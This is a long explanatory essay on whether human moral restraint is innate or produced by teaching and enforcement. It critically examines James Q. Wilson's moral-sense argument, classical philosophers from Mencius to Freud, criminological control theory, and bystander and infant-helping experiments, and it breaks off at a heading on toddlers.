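# Are people good by default or by constraint? How moral psychology explains moral restraint

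## What does it mean to call goodness the default or the product of constraint?

Moral restraint means not doing something one wants to do, or would gain from, when it would wrong or harm someone else. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about where it comes from. Some think it is part of human nature, though bad conditions can spoil it. Others think human nature works against it, so parents, laws, neighbours or a person's own willpower must maintain it.

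In *The Moral Sense*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1994) observed that most people refrain from wrongdoing even though much of it is easy, profitable and rarely punished. By his figures, three in a hundred thefts reported to the American police in 1986 led to a prison sentence. Victims reported at most a quarter of all thefts, so the chance of prison for any one theft was less than one in a hundred. Thieves also risk a fine, a lost job or their neighbours' contempt, but Wilson thought fear alone could not explain why most people refrain. He inferred a natural "moral sense", by which he meant a directly felt impression of some standards by which we ought to judge voluntary action.

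### Four senses of "default"

A default is what people do without some support, so whether people are good "by default" depends on which support is missing. At least four supports come up in this debate. Suppose a woman finds a wallet on an empty street, with cash and the owner's address inside, and posts it back.

| Sense of "default" | Support that is absent | What one would ask about the wallet |
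|---|---|---|
| Untaught | Teaching | Would someone whom nobody had ever taught about property send it back? |
| Effortless | Effort | Did she send it back without having to fight down a wish to keep the money? |
| Unenforced | Punishment and reputation | Would she send it back if nobody could ever find out? |
| Unselfish in motive | Personal gain | Did she do it for the owner's sake, and not for a reward or for praise? |

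Good behaviour can be the default in one sense but not in another. Suppose a woman returns a wallet she found, with no one watching. If she does it without a thought because her parents drilled her in returning lost things, her honesty is effortless and unenforced, but it was taught. If her rent is due and she has to resist keeping the money, her honesty is still unenforced, but it takes effort. A man who hands in a wallet at once because he expects a reward acts without effort or threat, but his motive is selfish. The owner gets the money back in all three cases, so a count of returned wallets cannot settle whether people are good by default in all four senses.

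An experiment has to remove one support for good behavior, such as teaching or enforcement, and leave the others in place. Infants are the obvious group for studying untaught behavior, but a helpful infant is poor evidence of how an adult in debt would act. Adults acting anonymously provide good evidence of how people behave without enforcement, though they have all been taught how to behave while growing up.

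### Constraint outside and inside the person

A constraint is whatever holds back a selfish act. Punishment and reputation are external constraints because they depend on what other people will do. Self-control and guilt are internal constraints, which a person has even when alone.

Wilson sorted theories of social order in a similar way. On one view, which he associated with the sociologist Émile Durkheim, people learn customs from their culture and follow them because they feel morally bound to. On the other, which he associated with Thomas Hobbes, self-interested individuals agree to rules so that they will not prey on one another, and each obeys as long as it benefits them. Psychologists call a social rule that a person follows for its own sake, even when no one would enforce it, an internalised norm. A person who lives by internalised norms is good without enforcement, but may have been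 taught every one of them.

Whether restraint is moral or merely prudent depends on its motive, not on whether the constraint is internal or external. A clerk who holds his tongue to protect his promotion is using self-control for his own sake, and so is a burglar who waits three weeks for a family to go on holiday. Prudence is restraint for one's own benefit, whether it comes from fear of the police or from one's own plans. Restraint for the sake of others requires a different motive, which is concern about what would happen to them.

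Guilt is hard to classify as either default goodness or constraint. Someone who returns a wallet because guilt would keep her awake seems to be looking after her own comfort, but she would sleep well if she did not care at all about the owner or the rule. Her guilt is therefore evidence that she holds some standard, though that standard might be concern for the owner or only an old dread of her father's anger.

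### Proximate and ultimate explanation

Arguments about selfishness often confuse two kinds of explanation for the same act. A proximate explanation is the motive or mechanism at work in the individual, and an ultimate explanation is the reason natural selection favoured that motive or mechanism.

A mother gets up at three in the morning for her crying baby. The proximate explanation is that she is attached to the child and its crying distresses her. The ultimate explanation is that parents who felt this way left more surviving children than parents who did not. She need not want descendants or know about genes. Wilson argued that selection favoured a general readiness for attachment rather than a specific wish to reproduce. As evidence, he cited mothers with both an adopted and a biological child, who report no difference in their feelings toward the two. These reports are weak evidence,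 because mothers may be reluctant to admit a difference. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would spend years caring for an adopted child if their motive were to spread their own genes.

The primatologist Frans de Waal (2003), in *Morality and the Social Instincts*, traced much of the confusion to the word "selfish". In ordinary English, a selfish act is one that a person intends for his own benefit. Genes are molecules and have no intentions, so "selfish" genes do not imply that people have selfish motives. But untaught motives are not necessarily kind either, since natural selection could favour greed and spite as well as tenderness.

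### Mencius and Xunzi

The oldest full statement of the dispute is Chinese. Mencius (or Mengzi), a Confucian teacher who lived from roughly 380 to 300 BCE, during constant war between the Chinese states, held that human nature is good. He asked his listeners to imagine someone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. Anyone, he said, would feel alarm and dismay, and not because they wanted to get on good terms with the parents, win praise from the neighbours, or avoid the unpleasant sound of the child's screams. His list rules out selfish motives, and the suddenness leaves no time for calculation. Mencius did not claim that everyone would run to the well; as Robert Eno (2016) stresses in *Mencius*, a translation with notes, the claim is about what everyone would feel.

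Mencius went on from this feeling to describe four beginnings of virtue, which most writers call sprouts and Eno calls seeds. Commiseration grows into humanity, shame into righteousness, deference into ritual propriety, and the sense of right and wrong into wisdom. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi’s Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018), he gave no thought experiment for the sense of right and wrong because his contemporaries already accepted it.

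Mencius often said that the sprouts of goodness can die. Asked what he meant by a good nature, he answered that people have something in them that can become good. He observed that most young men behave well in years of good harvest and most turn vicious in years of famine, although they started out alike. He compared a bad man to Ox Mountain, a hill outside a capital city that axes and grazing cattle had stripped so bare that visitors assumed it had never had trees. Mencius therefore held that the beginnings of goodness are untaught and unselfish, and that people feel a pang without effort when they see a child about to fall into a well, but that these beginnings need tending to grow into virtue.

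Mencius's example of the child at the well is limited evidence about moral restraint because the onlooker isn't tempted to let the child drown and gains nothing if it does. Someone could feel real horror at the scene and still cheat the child's father at market the next morning. Mencius comes closer to a test of restraint with a starving beggar who refuses food that someone has trampled on. But he immediately contrasts the beggar with an official who takes a huge salary without asking whether it is right to accept it.

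A generation or two later, Xunzi took the opposite side in *The Nature of Man is Evil*. He argued that people naturally seek gain, envy one another and want pleasure, and that following these desires leads them to robbery and disorder. He compared becoming good to straightening crooked wood by steaming and bending it. His best example is a hungry man who sees food but waits for his elders to eat first. The man naturally wants to eat, so his courtesy must come from something other than his nature. In the translation that Will Buckingham quotes in *Xunzi on Crafting Ourselves*, human goodness is "a matter of deliberate effort". On this view, goodness is neither untaught nor effortless, so it is not the default in either of those senses.

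Xunzi also proposed a test, which was to remove the ruler's authority, the rules of proper conduct, the laws and the punishments. He predicted that the strong would immediately rob the weak. But his test removes teaching and enforcement at the same time, so even if he was right about the result, nobody could say which of the two had been holding people back. Wilson remarked that when law and order breaks down completely, most people do not loot, even in the poorest neighbourhoods, though he gave no figures. A follower of Xunzi could easily reply that the people who stayed at home had years of training. Their conduct is evidence that they did not need police to restrain them that night, but it doesn't show how they would have behaved without the training.

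Mencius and Xunzi disagree partly over the meaning of *xing*, which translators render as "nature". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Xunzi used the word for the faculties and desires people have from birth, that Mencius used it differently, and that both thought everyone has the capacity to become good. They still disagree about whether people have any inclination toward the good of others before they are taught. If people have none, it is hard to explain how morality started. Chenyang Li's *Xunzi on the Origin of Goodness* points out that Xunzi allowed no supernatural source of goodness, yet needed goodness to emerge among people with only a bad nature. Xunzi credited sage-kings with inventing the rules, but this leaves the sage-kings' own goodness unexplained. De Waal raises the same objection to what he calls veneer theory, the modern view that morality is a thin cultural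 layer over a selfish nature.

### Hobbes and his critics

Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* (1651) is about enforcement. Where no common power keeps people in awe, he wrote, they live in a state of war, by which he meant a known readiness to fight more than the fighting itself. He reasoned that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Two people who want the same thing can therefore both hope to get it, and each has reason to fear the other. The safest course is to strike first. Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake, so even those who would gladly live within modest bounds must attack to survive.

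A few aggressors and a good deal of uncertainty are therefore enough to cause a general war, even if most people are not wicked. Parents who cared only about their children, and not about themselves, might strike first for the same reason.

Hobbes asked readers who doubted him to consider their own habits. A man arms himself for a journey, bolts his doors at night and locks his chests against his own children and servants, even though his country has laws and officers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lock is worth buying even if almost everyone is honest and only one visitor in a thousand steals. Hobbes added that neither he nor the man with the locks was accusing human nature, because desires are not sins and nothing is unjust before there is law.

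Hobbes denied outright that goodness is the default in two of the four senses. His claim about enforcement was that promises bind only through "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture", and his claim about motive was that the object of every voluntary act is some good to the person who does it. One can accept either claim without the other. If "some good to himself" includes the satisfaction of seeing another person safe, the claim about motive is true of everyone and rules nothing out. Otherwise, the mother at three in the morning looks like a counterexample.

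Adam Smith opened *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), in the chapter *Of Sympathy*, by observing that however selfish we suppose man to be, the happiness of others is necessary to him, though he gets nothing from it "except the pleasure of seeing it". Only someone who already wants the other person to do well feels that pleasure, so it can hardly be the reason for wanting it. Smith added that pity is an original passion of human nature and is not confined to the virtuous. He was claiming that people have an unselfish feeling for others that nobody taught them. It would be a much larger claim to say that this feeling prevails whenever it conflicts with self-interest, since a person can feel pity and still act like a ruffian.

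Francis Hutcheson had already defended the same two senses of default in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725). He wrote against Bernard Mandeville, a satirist who traced virtue to pride and flattery. The second half of the book, available in a modernised text as *Ideas of virtue and moral good* (2011), sets out a universal moral sense by which people perceive virtue and vice and approve or disapprove of them. Hutcheson added an instinct to benevolence, which his account needed because a spectator can approve of honesty in others without giving up anything himself.

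According to Wilson, David Hume thought that parents naturally love their children, but that justice is an artifice, a set of rules people maintain because the rules make their property secure. For Hume, then, kindness within the family is untaught and unselfish, while not stealing from strangers depends on a convention that people had to invent and must learn. Most of what counts as moral restraint depends on convention in this way. Evidence that people are naturally affectionate would therefore not affect Hume's view of why they refrain from theft.

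### Rousseau and Freud

Jean-Jacques Rousseau agreed with Hobbes that society is not natural but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), the earliest humans live alone, want little, and feel pity at the sight of suffering before they have any schooling or law. Rivalry, vanity and property come later, with society, and make them cruel. Rousseau therefore held that people are mild without being taught or forced to be, and he blamed much of what Xunzi called training for making them cruel. Wilson dismissed as implausible the idea of a man born with no inclination to civil society. De Waal rejected Hobbes's starting point because humans descend from apes and monkeys that already lived in groups, so they never lived alone, and this objection applies to Rousseau too. Rousseau could still be right about pity, because an animal that lives in groups may feel it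 as well.

Sigmund Freud placed the constraint inside the person. In de Waal's summary, Freud derived civilisation from the renunciation of instinct and the building of a cultural superego, the part of the mind that judges and forbids. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Freud argued that a small child is angry with the parents who thwart it but dares not attack them, because it needs them and fears losing their love. Instead, the child internalises their authority, and the aggression it could not direct at them turns against the child as conscience. The adult feels this as guilt, and Freud thought it explained why scrupulous people often reproach themselves more harshly than careless people do.

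On Freud's account, restraint is learned and takes effort, and it begins in fear and anger rather than in any original concern for others. He could still explain why the woman posts back the wallet when nobody is looking, because she has internalized her parents' prohibitions as a superego. Her honesty therefore fits Freud's view as well as Hutcheson's. To choose between them, we would need to know whether children show concern for others before they internalize a parent's prohibitions.

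## What did James Q. Wilson argue, and how well does the argument hold?

Wilson turned to the moral sense after three decades of writing mostly about bureaucracy, crime and politics. In *Thinking About Crime* (1975), he annoyed many criminologists by insisting that penalties matter and that criminals, like most people, weigh what they stand to lose and gain. He considered *The Moral Sense* (1993) his most important book, according to a former student's memorial essay in the Claremont Review of Books. He had given a short version of its argument, under the same title, in his 1992 presidential address to the American Political Science Association.

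Wilson opened the address with the two rival explanations of social order, Durkheim's from moral obligation and Hobbes's from self-interest. On Durkheim's view, most people obey the rules without thinking about it. Wilson admitted that this view had lost support among social scientists, and he partly accepted their reasons: it could sound complacent, it played down conflict, and it lacked the theoretical power of the assumption that people always seek their own interests. He wanted to revive a version in which culture is only part of the explanation. If people could learn whatever their culture taught, he thought, a tyrant could teach them anything, but 75 years of Soviet rule had failed to do that.

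Wilson thought people are born disposed to certain sentiments, which they fall back on when moral rules conflict, but not born knowing the rules themselves. He did not deny that people are selfish. In a line quoted in The New Criterion's review, he wrote of a "core self" that wants to advance its own interests and can also judge disinterestedly how to advance them.

### Why don't more people steal?

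Wilson first argued that most people refrain from theft even though it rarely leads to prison. He added other cases where people do more than self-interest requires. They keep promises that have become inconvenient, vote in elections that one vote will not decide, and give to charities that offer them no recognition.

The theft figures give the risk of prison for a single theft, so they understate the risk of stealing regularly. On Wilson's numbers, the risk for one theft is at most 0.75 per cent (3 per cent of a quarter). Someone who stole once a week for a year at that risk would have about a one in three chance of going to prison, since 1 − 0.9925^52 is roughly 0.32. That is enough to deter a prudent person from stealing regularly, but it doesn't explain why the same person doesn't steal a stranger's coat left on an empty chair. People also act on the risk they believe they run, as Wilson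 had argued in his work on crime, and few know the statistics.

Concern for reputation could explain why a man would leave the coat alone. In *Is There a Social Science of Morality?*, the philosopher Scott Soames notes a point that Wilson took from the economist Robert Frank. A reputation for honesty is valuable and hard to fake, so the most reliable way to get one is to be habitually honest. A man with that habit would leave the coat alone even with nobody in the room, although he might have acquired the habit for selfish reasons. Being smacked and scolded as a child could give him the same habit. The theft figures are therefore decent evidence that most people refrain from stealing without an immediate threat of prison, but they don't show whether this restraint is untaught or unselfish.

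### Hirschi's control theory

The American criminologist Travis Hirschi had asked Wilson's question a generation earlier. In *Causes of Delinquency* (1969), he argued that criminologists should explain why most people conform. He thought the wish to offend needs no special explanation, because stealing is quicker than working and hitting someone can be satisfying. His approach, called control theory, differed from most theories at the time, which explained crime by a special motive, such as frustrated ambition or the values of a gang.

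Hirschi argued that bonds to society keep people from offending. People are attached to others, have a job or an education that an arrest would damage, spend their time on ordinary activities, and believe in the rules to some degree. When these bonds are weak, a person is free to offend, but nothing compels him to.

Hirschi tested this with questionnaires from some 4,000 secondary-school students in the Richmond area of California. Boys who were close to their parents, such as those who discussed their thoughts and plans with their fathers, reported fewer offences. Hirschi thought this was because they were more likely to have their parents in mind when tempted. Direct supervision seemed an unlikely explanation, because an offence takes only a few minutes and parents are usually somewhere else. However, the survey covered only one point in time, and a boy's offending may also have harmed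 his relationship with his parents.

Hirschi and Wilson both thought that attachment keeps people honest, but Hirschi took selfish wishes for granted and saw attachment as a constraint on them. He thought conscience lay in a person's ties to others, so someone who lost those ties would lose much of his conscience too. Wilson thought that people are born wanting attachment and that real concern for others grows out of it. Hirschi's questionnaires can't settle this, because a boy who refrains from stealing because of his mother would give the same answers whether he cared about her feelings or feared her temper.

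In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), written with Michael Gottfredson, Hirschi moved his emphasis from social bonds to self-control, which they understood as a tendency to consider the long-term drawbacks of an act. They thought children acquire it when parents watch them, notice misbehaviour and punish it, and that differences between children are fairly stable from about the age of eight or ten. In this version, restraint is taught and is mostly prudence. The criminologist Ronald Akers objected that the theory was circular if the only evidence of low self-control was the offending it was meant to explain. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring self-control separately from offending.

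The same objection could undermine Wilson's argument. If the only evidence for a moral sense is that people commit fewer crimes than expected, the moral sense cannot explain why. He needed independent evidence for it, and he looked for that evidence in the family.

### Child care and infanticide

A sceptic might say that parents put up with years of expense and broken sleep because their children will later work and support them in old age. Wilson replied that this cannot explain why grown children feel they owe their parents anything, since they have already been raised and could simply leave.

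Several historians had made a more serious objection, that parental love is a recent invention in Europe. Edward Shorter, for example, pointed to the eighteenth-century use of wet nurses and foundling homes. Wilson thought it a mistake to infer parents' feelings from how they treated their children, because poverty also affects treatment. Women who worked on farms, for instance, often could not breastfeed. He preferred Linda Pollock's study of more than 400 British and American diaries and autobiographies from the sixteenth to the nineteenth centuries, in which parents and children seem as fond of one another as they are now. But diarists had to be able to write, so they are a poor guide to the feelings of the mothers who left babies at foundling homes.

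Infanticide is the hardest case for Wilson. Parents left 164,319 babies in French foundling homes in 1833, when babies left in such homes often died of neglect. A survey of 112 preindustrial societies rated infanticide as "common" in about a third of them, though it did not define "common".

Wilson argued that if a mother's love were only a convention, some societies would kill healthy babies in times of plenty, because even an easy baby is a nuisance for years. Some would also kill two-year-olds, who are often more trouble than newborns. As far as he could tell, neither happens. In another collection, anthropologists had recorded a cultural justification for infanticide in 112 instances, and all but 15 involved food shortage, deformity or doubt about who the father was. Parents who kill a baby usually do so within hours of the birth and almost never after the first year. Wilson thought this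 was because they have to act before they bond with the child. In the few cases that scholars witnessed, the mother was very distressed if the baby did not die almost at once.

This is probably Wilson's best argument, because it makes predictions that could have failed. It also concerns moral restraint directly, since an exhausted parent would often gain by being rid of a baby. But the evidence is thin, because the 112 instances are justifications people gave rather than a count of deaths, and people tend to give respectable reasons for terrible acts.

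The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1995), in *The Moral Sense, by James Q. Wilson*, raised the deeper objection that a society that badly neglected its children would probably die out, whether the neglect came from genes or custom, and we might never hear of it. The absence of societies that kill toddlers could therefore reflect which customs last rather than what mothers feel. This explanation works best for extreme practices. A society could occasionally kill a healthy baby and still survive, so if such killings are as rare as Wilson believed, their rarity still needs explaining.

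A calculating parent might also follow the pattern Wilson described, killing a child early, before putting much effort into raising it, and only when it was unlikely to live. But this parent must already want children who survive, despite the great sacrifice of raising them, and it is hard to explain why he would if he cared only about his own comfort.

### From one's own children to other people

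Wilson next tried to explain how attachment reaches beyond kin. Human infants need years of care while their brains develop, and he thought the attachment that secures this care is loose enough to extend to others. Besides the reports of adoptive mothers, he cited adopted children who say their parents loved them like biological children, and studies in which adoptive parents are, if anything, more protective and less controlling than biological ones. He also pointed to pets, since people are drawn to animals with the large eyes, soft skin and friendly manners of babies, and he suggested that social scientists take the idea of "cute" more seriously.

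Step-parents are more likely than biological parents to abuse a child, and Wilson acknowledged that differences in income do not account for this. Adoptive parents probably do better because they wanted a child and an agency has usually vetted them, whereas step-parents take on a child by marrying its parent. Adoption is therefore good evidence that people can love a child who does not share their genes, but weaker evidence that attachment spreads to people they have not chosen, which includes most strangers.

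Affection is also different from following a rule, and Soames adds to Wilson's argument an explanation of how one leads to the other. Children play games with people they like and admire, and the rules of a game apply to anyone who takes a given part. Each child has an interest in keeping the rules, because otherwise the game ends. But a child who cheats also insults his friends and falls short of the person he wants to be. Over time he comes to keep the rules even when nobody is looking, which makes them internalised norms.

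This account is believable, but it involves a lot of teaching, much of it by other children. Wrong thought most sociologists would accept nearly all of Wilson's general picture and attribute the moral sense to socialisation, the process by which people learn the norms of their group. Wrong saw no need for a biological basis. Wilson replied that children learn some things far more easily than others. Experimenters can condition a child to fear rats and spiders but not opera glasses. Wilson thought children were similarly prepared to learn concern for others, and he relied on early studies of infants and toddlers for support.

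### Sympathy and the lone bystander

In the book, Wilson divided the moral sense into sympathy, fairness, self-control and duty. In the address he developed only sympathy and fairness.

Wilson's main evidence on adult sympathy came from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who staged emergencies in shops, offices and laundromats and found that a lone bystander was more likely to help than a group was. Wilson argued that if people helped to be admired, they would help more often in front of an audience. Since they help less often, he concluded that a lone bystander responds to "the voice within".

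In the best known of these experiments, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students in a laboratory overhear what they took to be another participant having an epileptic seizure. Each student believed that either nobody else was listening, or that one or four other people they couldn't see were. Those who thought others were listening felt less responsible and were slower to report the seizure. According to Psych Web's *Bystander Apathy*, 85 per cent of students responded when they thought they were alone with the victim, and 31 per cent when they thought four others were listening.

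Wilson's inference from the result is weaker than the result itself. A lone witness is the only person who can help and the only person anyone can blame, so fear of blame would produce the same difference as conscience. The students also knew they were in an experiment and that the researchers would find out what they had done. A test of whether people help without enforcement would need a witness who was sure nobody would ever know he had been there.

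The experiments are also consistent with a victim having almost the same chance of getting help from five listeners as from one. If each of the five had an independent 31 per cent chance of responding, the chance that at least one would respond is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84 per cent. The experiments therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that victims in a crowd get no help.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public disputes in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated arguments to serious violence. A bystander counted as intervening if he tried to calm the conflict, for example by gesturing, standing between the two people or pulling one of them away, or if he comforted or helped a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the clips. The rate did not differ significantly between the three countries,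 and the odds that someone would intervene rose by about 10 per cent with each additional bystander.

On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most did nothing that the coders counted as help. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* lists limits that the researchers noted. Their definition of help was broad, and the footage came from nightlife districts where some bystanders had probably been drinking. They also counted everyone except the two people in the original dispute as a bystander, including any friends of either one. The footage is good evidence that people often take some risk to stop a fight, but it doesn't show their motives, and they were acting in public, where others could admire or blame them.

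### Fairness, self-control and duty

On fairness, Wilson cited experiments from the 1960s in which researchers hired men to conduct interviews and paid them per interview. They told some of the men that they were unqualified, which implied that the rate was too generous, and told others that they were fully qualified. The supposedly overpaid men did fewer interviews, which meant less income, but did them better. Men who thought they were underpaid rushed through more interviews and did them worse. Wilson took this as evidence that people want their pay to match what they deserve. But a man whose employer has just called him unqualified may also work carefully to prove the employer wrong or to keep the job.

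Wilson also observed that people resent a queue-jumper even when they lose nothing by it. This is better evidence that people hold a disinterested standard, but it only shows that they apply it to others. They might well jump the queue themselves if they were late for a film.

Self-control matters most for moral restraint, and in the book Wilson treated it as moral as well as prudent. As Soames explains it, self-control includes resisting temptation in order to keep a promise or return someone's affection, as well as for one's own long-term good. Wilson argued that our social impulses can hold many of our selfish ones in check because both come from the oldest parts of the nervous system. If sociability depended only on the newer parts of the brain, he thought, hunger, sex, fear and anger would often override it. On this view, some restraint takes no willpower, because one impulse checks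 another. But we can't infer how strong a brain system is from its age, so anger may still override affection even if both are equally old.

Wilson used "duty" to mean a disposition to honour obligations even when doing so is against one's narrow interest. His most memorable example is the American airmen whom the North Vietnamese imprisoned and tortured in Hanoi. Held in solitary cells, they communicated by tapping coded messages and put unity with the other prisoners ahead of their own relief. Self-interest in any ordinary sense cannot explain this. But the airmen did care about their comrades' good opinion, and Wilson thought their loyalty depended on staying in contact. Their conduct shows how much people will suffer for a group they belong to, but it does little to explain why a shopper doesn't rob a stranger.

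### How far the moral sense reaches

Wilson admitted most of this. At the end of the address, he called the moral sense "a small candle flame" that flickers in the winds of passion, greed and ideology. He said it cannot settle a choice between two people we love. He also said it extends mainly to kin, so people may come to think of outsiders as less than human. He thought people need moral reasoning to extend it further.

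This concession damages Wilson's opening argument more than he acknowledged. Theft is very often from strangers, or from companies for which people feel no affection. It is therefore hardest to explain why people don't steal where, on Wilson's own account, the moral sense is weakest. Affection for children and friends can explain why people treat their families well, but something else must explain much of why they don't shoplift.

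Critics also complained that Wilson never made clear what the moral sense was. *The Origins of Morality*, a review in First Things, notes that he described it variously as a belief, a capacity, a set of habits, feelings and dispositions. The differences matter here because a capacity may be inborn, while a habit has to be acquired. The review also points out a tension in Wilson's use of twin and adoption studies. He cited them to show that children are not blank slates, but admitted that they cast doubt on how much the family shapes character, even though he thought the moral sense develops in the family. Wrong added that a moral sense this general gives little guidance beyond being nice to one another, especially to children, and cooperating on important projects.

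Soames's main objection concerned strangers. People in every society have had parents, playmates and friends, yet only a few societies have held that everyone is entitled to fair treatment, and those few came to the idea late. Wilson traced the idea to northern and western Europe, where, from about 300 CE, marriage slowly came to depend on the couple's consent rather than the control of their clans, with the Church's support. Later, he argued, English courts developed a broader idea of individual rights while settling disputes over land. Soames asked what Wilson could say about people whose culture never went through these changes. If moral obligations rest on the attachments people actually have, it is unclear why such people would be wrong to cheat an outsider.

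If restraint towards strangers took centuries of marriage customs and property law to produce, then people largely learn it rather than show it by default, even if it draws on an untaught capacity for attachment. Wilson's position would then be closer than he suggested to Hume's view that respect for a stranger's property rests on convention.

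## Are young children good before they are taught?

Wilson claims that children are prepared to learn concern for others. Nobody could test this by raising children without any moral teaching, so psychologists study children who have not yet had much of it. But a child's age is only a rough guide to whether a trait was taught. A six-month-old has already had half a year of feeding and soothing and could have learned from it, while a trait that appears at age ten could still be untaught, as puberty is.

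### The helper and the hinderer

The best-known experiment is in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). Infants of six and ten months watched a wooden shape with large eyes, the climber, try and fail to get up a steep hill. On its next attempt, either a "helper" shape pushed it to the top from below or a "hinderer" shape pushed it back to the bottom from above. The two scenes alternated until the infant began to lose interest. An experimenter then offered the infant the helper and the hinderer and noted which one it reached for. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 of the six-month-olds reached for the helper.

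The researchers then replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Infants no longer preferred the shape that pushed it upwards, so a liking for upward movement could not explain the first result. In another experiment, infants preferred a helper to a neutral shape and a neutral shape to a hinderer, which suggests that they were drawn to helping and also put off by hindering.

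Neither puppet had done anything to the infant. In a passage quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman, the researchers called the infant an "unaffected, unrelated (and therefore unbiased) third party" and counted its choice as one component of moral judgement. Hamlin went further in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, arguing that people have an innate moral core that stays largely intact throughout life and limits how experience can shape their morality.

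Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, offered a simpler explanation. In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top, and infants may like any shape they have seen alongside something lively, such as bouncing. When the researchers made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it there, infants tended to choose the hinderer.

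Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the climber's eyes mattered. If the climber doesn't look uphill, an infant can't easily tell that it wants to go there, or that a push downhill thwarts it. She compared the effect of the bouncing with that of the climber's gaze, and found that infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal. The reply is fair, but it meant that a small detail of the puppets could decide the result, so any later failure could be excused in the same way.

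Several later attempts at replication failed. In another of Hamlin and Wynn's shows, a puppet tried to open a box with a toy inside, and 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that helped. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to replicate this. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and half of the infants (16 of 32) reached for the helper.

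### What 37 laboratories found

ManyBabies is a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiment and pool their results. Its ManyBabies4 project repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents, with Hamlin as senior author. The researchers fixed their methods and analysis in advance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 49.34 per cent of infants chose the helper. In the non-social version, with an inanimate object in place of the climber, 55.85 per cent chose the shape that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

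The laboratories tested 1,018 infants, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and included 567 of them in the analysis, which is why accounts of the project differ on its size. Excluding 44 per cent is a lot, even for research on babies, who cry, fall asleep or decline to choose. But it would bias the result only if the excluded infants had different preferences from the rest, and there is no obvious reason to think they did.

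The null result is strong evidence against a large preference for helpers in this version of the show. If about half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, so the true figure is unlikely to be much above 55 per cent, compared with the original 88 and 100 per cent. Taken by itself, the original result is unlikely to be luck, because 12 infants choosing at random would all pick the helper only once in 4,096 attempts. The original procedure may have produced it, either by drawing on the infants' grasp of helping or through some feature of the display that nobody has identified.

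Reinecke (2025) notes in *Are babies moral blank slates?* that ManyBabies4 changed the original procedure by showing infants digital characters on video instead of a live show. She also quotes Michael Frank, who founded the consortium, warning against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong. A null result also does not show that infants are blank slates, because they may understand helping and still not care which puppet they hold.

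Video alone probably does not explain the failure in ManyBabies4. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants filmed puppets over Zoom. One puppet returned a ball that another had dropped, while a third took the ball away, and the infants looked longer at the puppet that returned it. But these infants were slightly older than those in ManyBabies4, the story was different, and looking is easier than reaching.

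In two further experiments, Woo and colleagues had a puppet act out of character in one of five scenes. When the odd act came last, the infants' preference showed up in one planned analysis but not in the others. When it came first, the preference disappeared. Parents both comfort a baby and take scissors away from it, so a preference that one inconsistent act can disrupt would be of little use for judging the people an infant knows.

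Woo and colleagues still consider the general preference robust because it holds up in meta-analyses, which pool many studies, including failed replications. But pooled estimates tend to be too high because researchers are less likely to publish null results, so a large study with its methods fixed in advance deserves more weight, at least for the hill scenario. The evidence for older children is more encouraging. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that 16-month-olds preferred someone who helped whichever of two characters needed it more, because its task was harder or because it was weaker. However, children that age have already had more than a year to learn.

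### Five-day-old babies

Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tried to rule out learning by testing five-day-old babies. Each newborn saw two side-by-side animations of plain grey balls, in two trials of up to a minute each. In both animations, a ball twice moved a little way up a slope and slid back. A second ball then pushed it to the top in the helping scene and to the bottom in the hindering scene. The 18 newborns looked at the helping scene for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering scene for 30.1, and 14 of them looked longer at helping.

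Another 18 newborns saw the same pushes applied to a ball that never moved by itself, and they showed no reliable preference overall. The researchers got a similar result with simpler scenes, in which one ball approached another or moved away from it. They then repeated the helping and hindering scenes with 18 new babies, and again 14 looked longer at helping. They had planned to repeat the non-social version, but the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns.

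These babies probably had not learned to prefer helping. In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*, Hamlin notes that babies of this age sleep much of the time and have probably never seen anyone being helpful or unhelpful. It is much less clear what they were responding to. In the helping scene, the push sends the first ball the way it was already heading, while in the hindering scene the push reverses it. A newborn who simply likes to see movements in the same direction would look longer at the helping scene without any idea of what help is. The non-social version does not rule this out, because its ball never moves by itself, so the push has no earlier movement to match. Geraci and colleagues consider it an open question whether infants' earliest responses are moral or merely social.

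The newborn result is also hard to reconcile with ManyBabies4, since it would be odd for babies to prefer helping at five days and be indifferent at eight months. Reaching for a toy may be a poor measure of what older infants like. Or 18 babies per group may be too few, and the effect may shrink when other laboratories repeat the experiment, as happened with the hill experiment.

Even if all these experiments had worked, we would have learned little from them about moral restraint. An infant who prefers the helper is judging someone else's conduct and gives up nothing by doing so, like the people who resent a queue-jumper.

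### Toddlers who help

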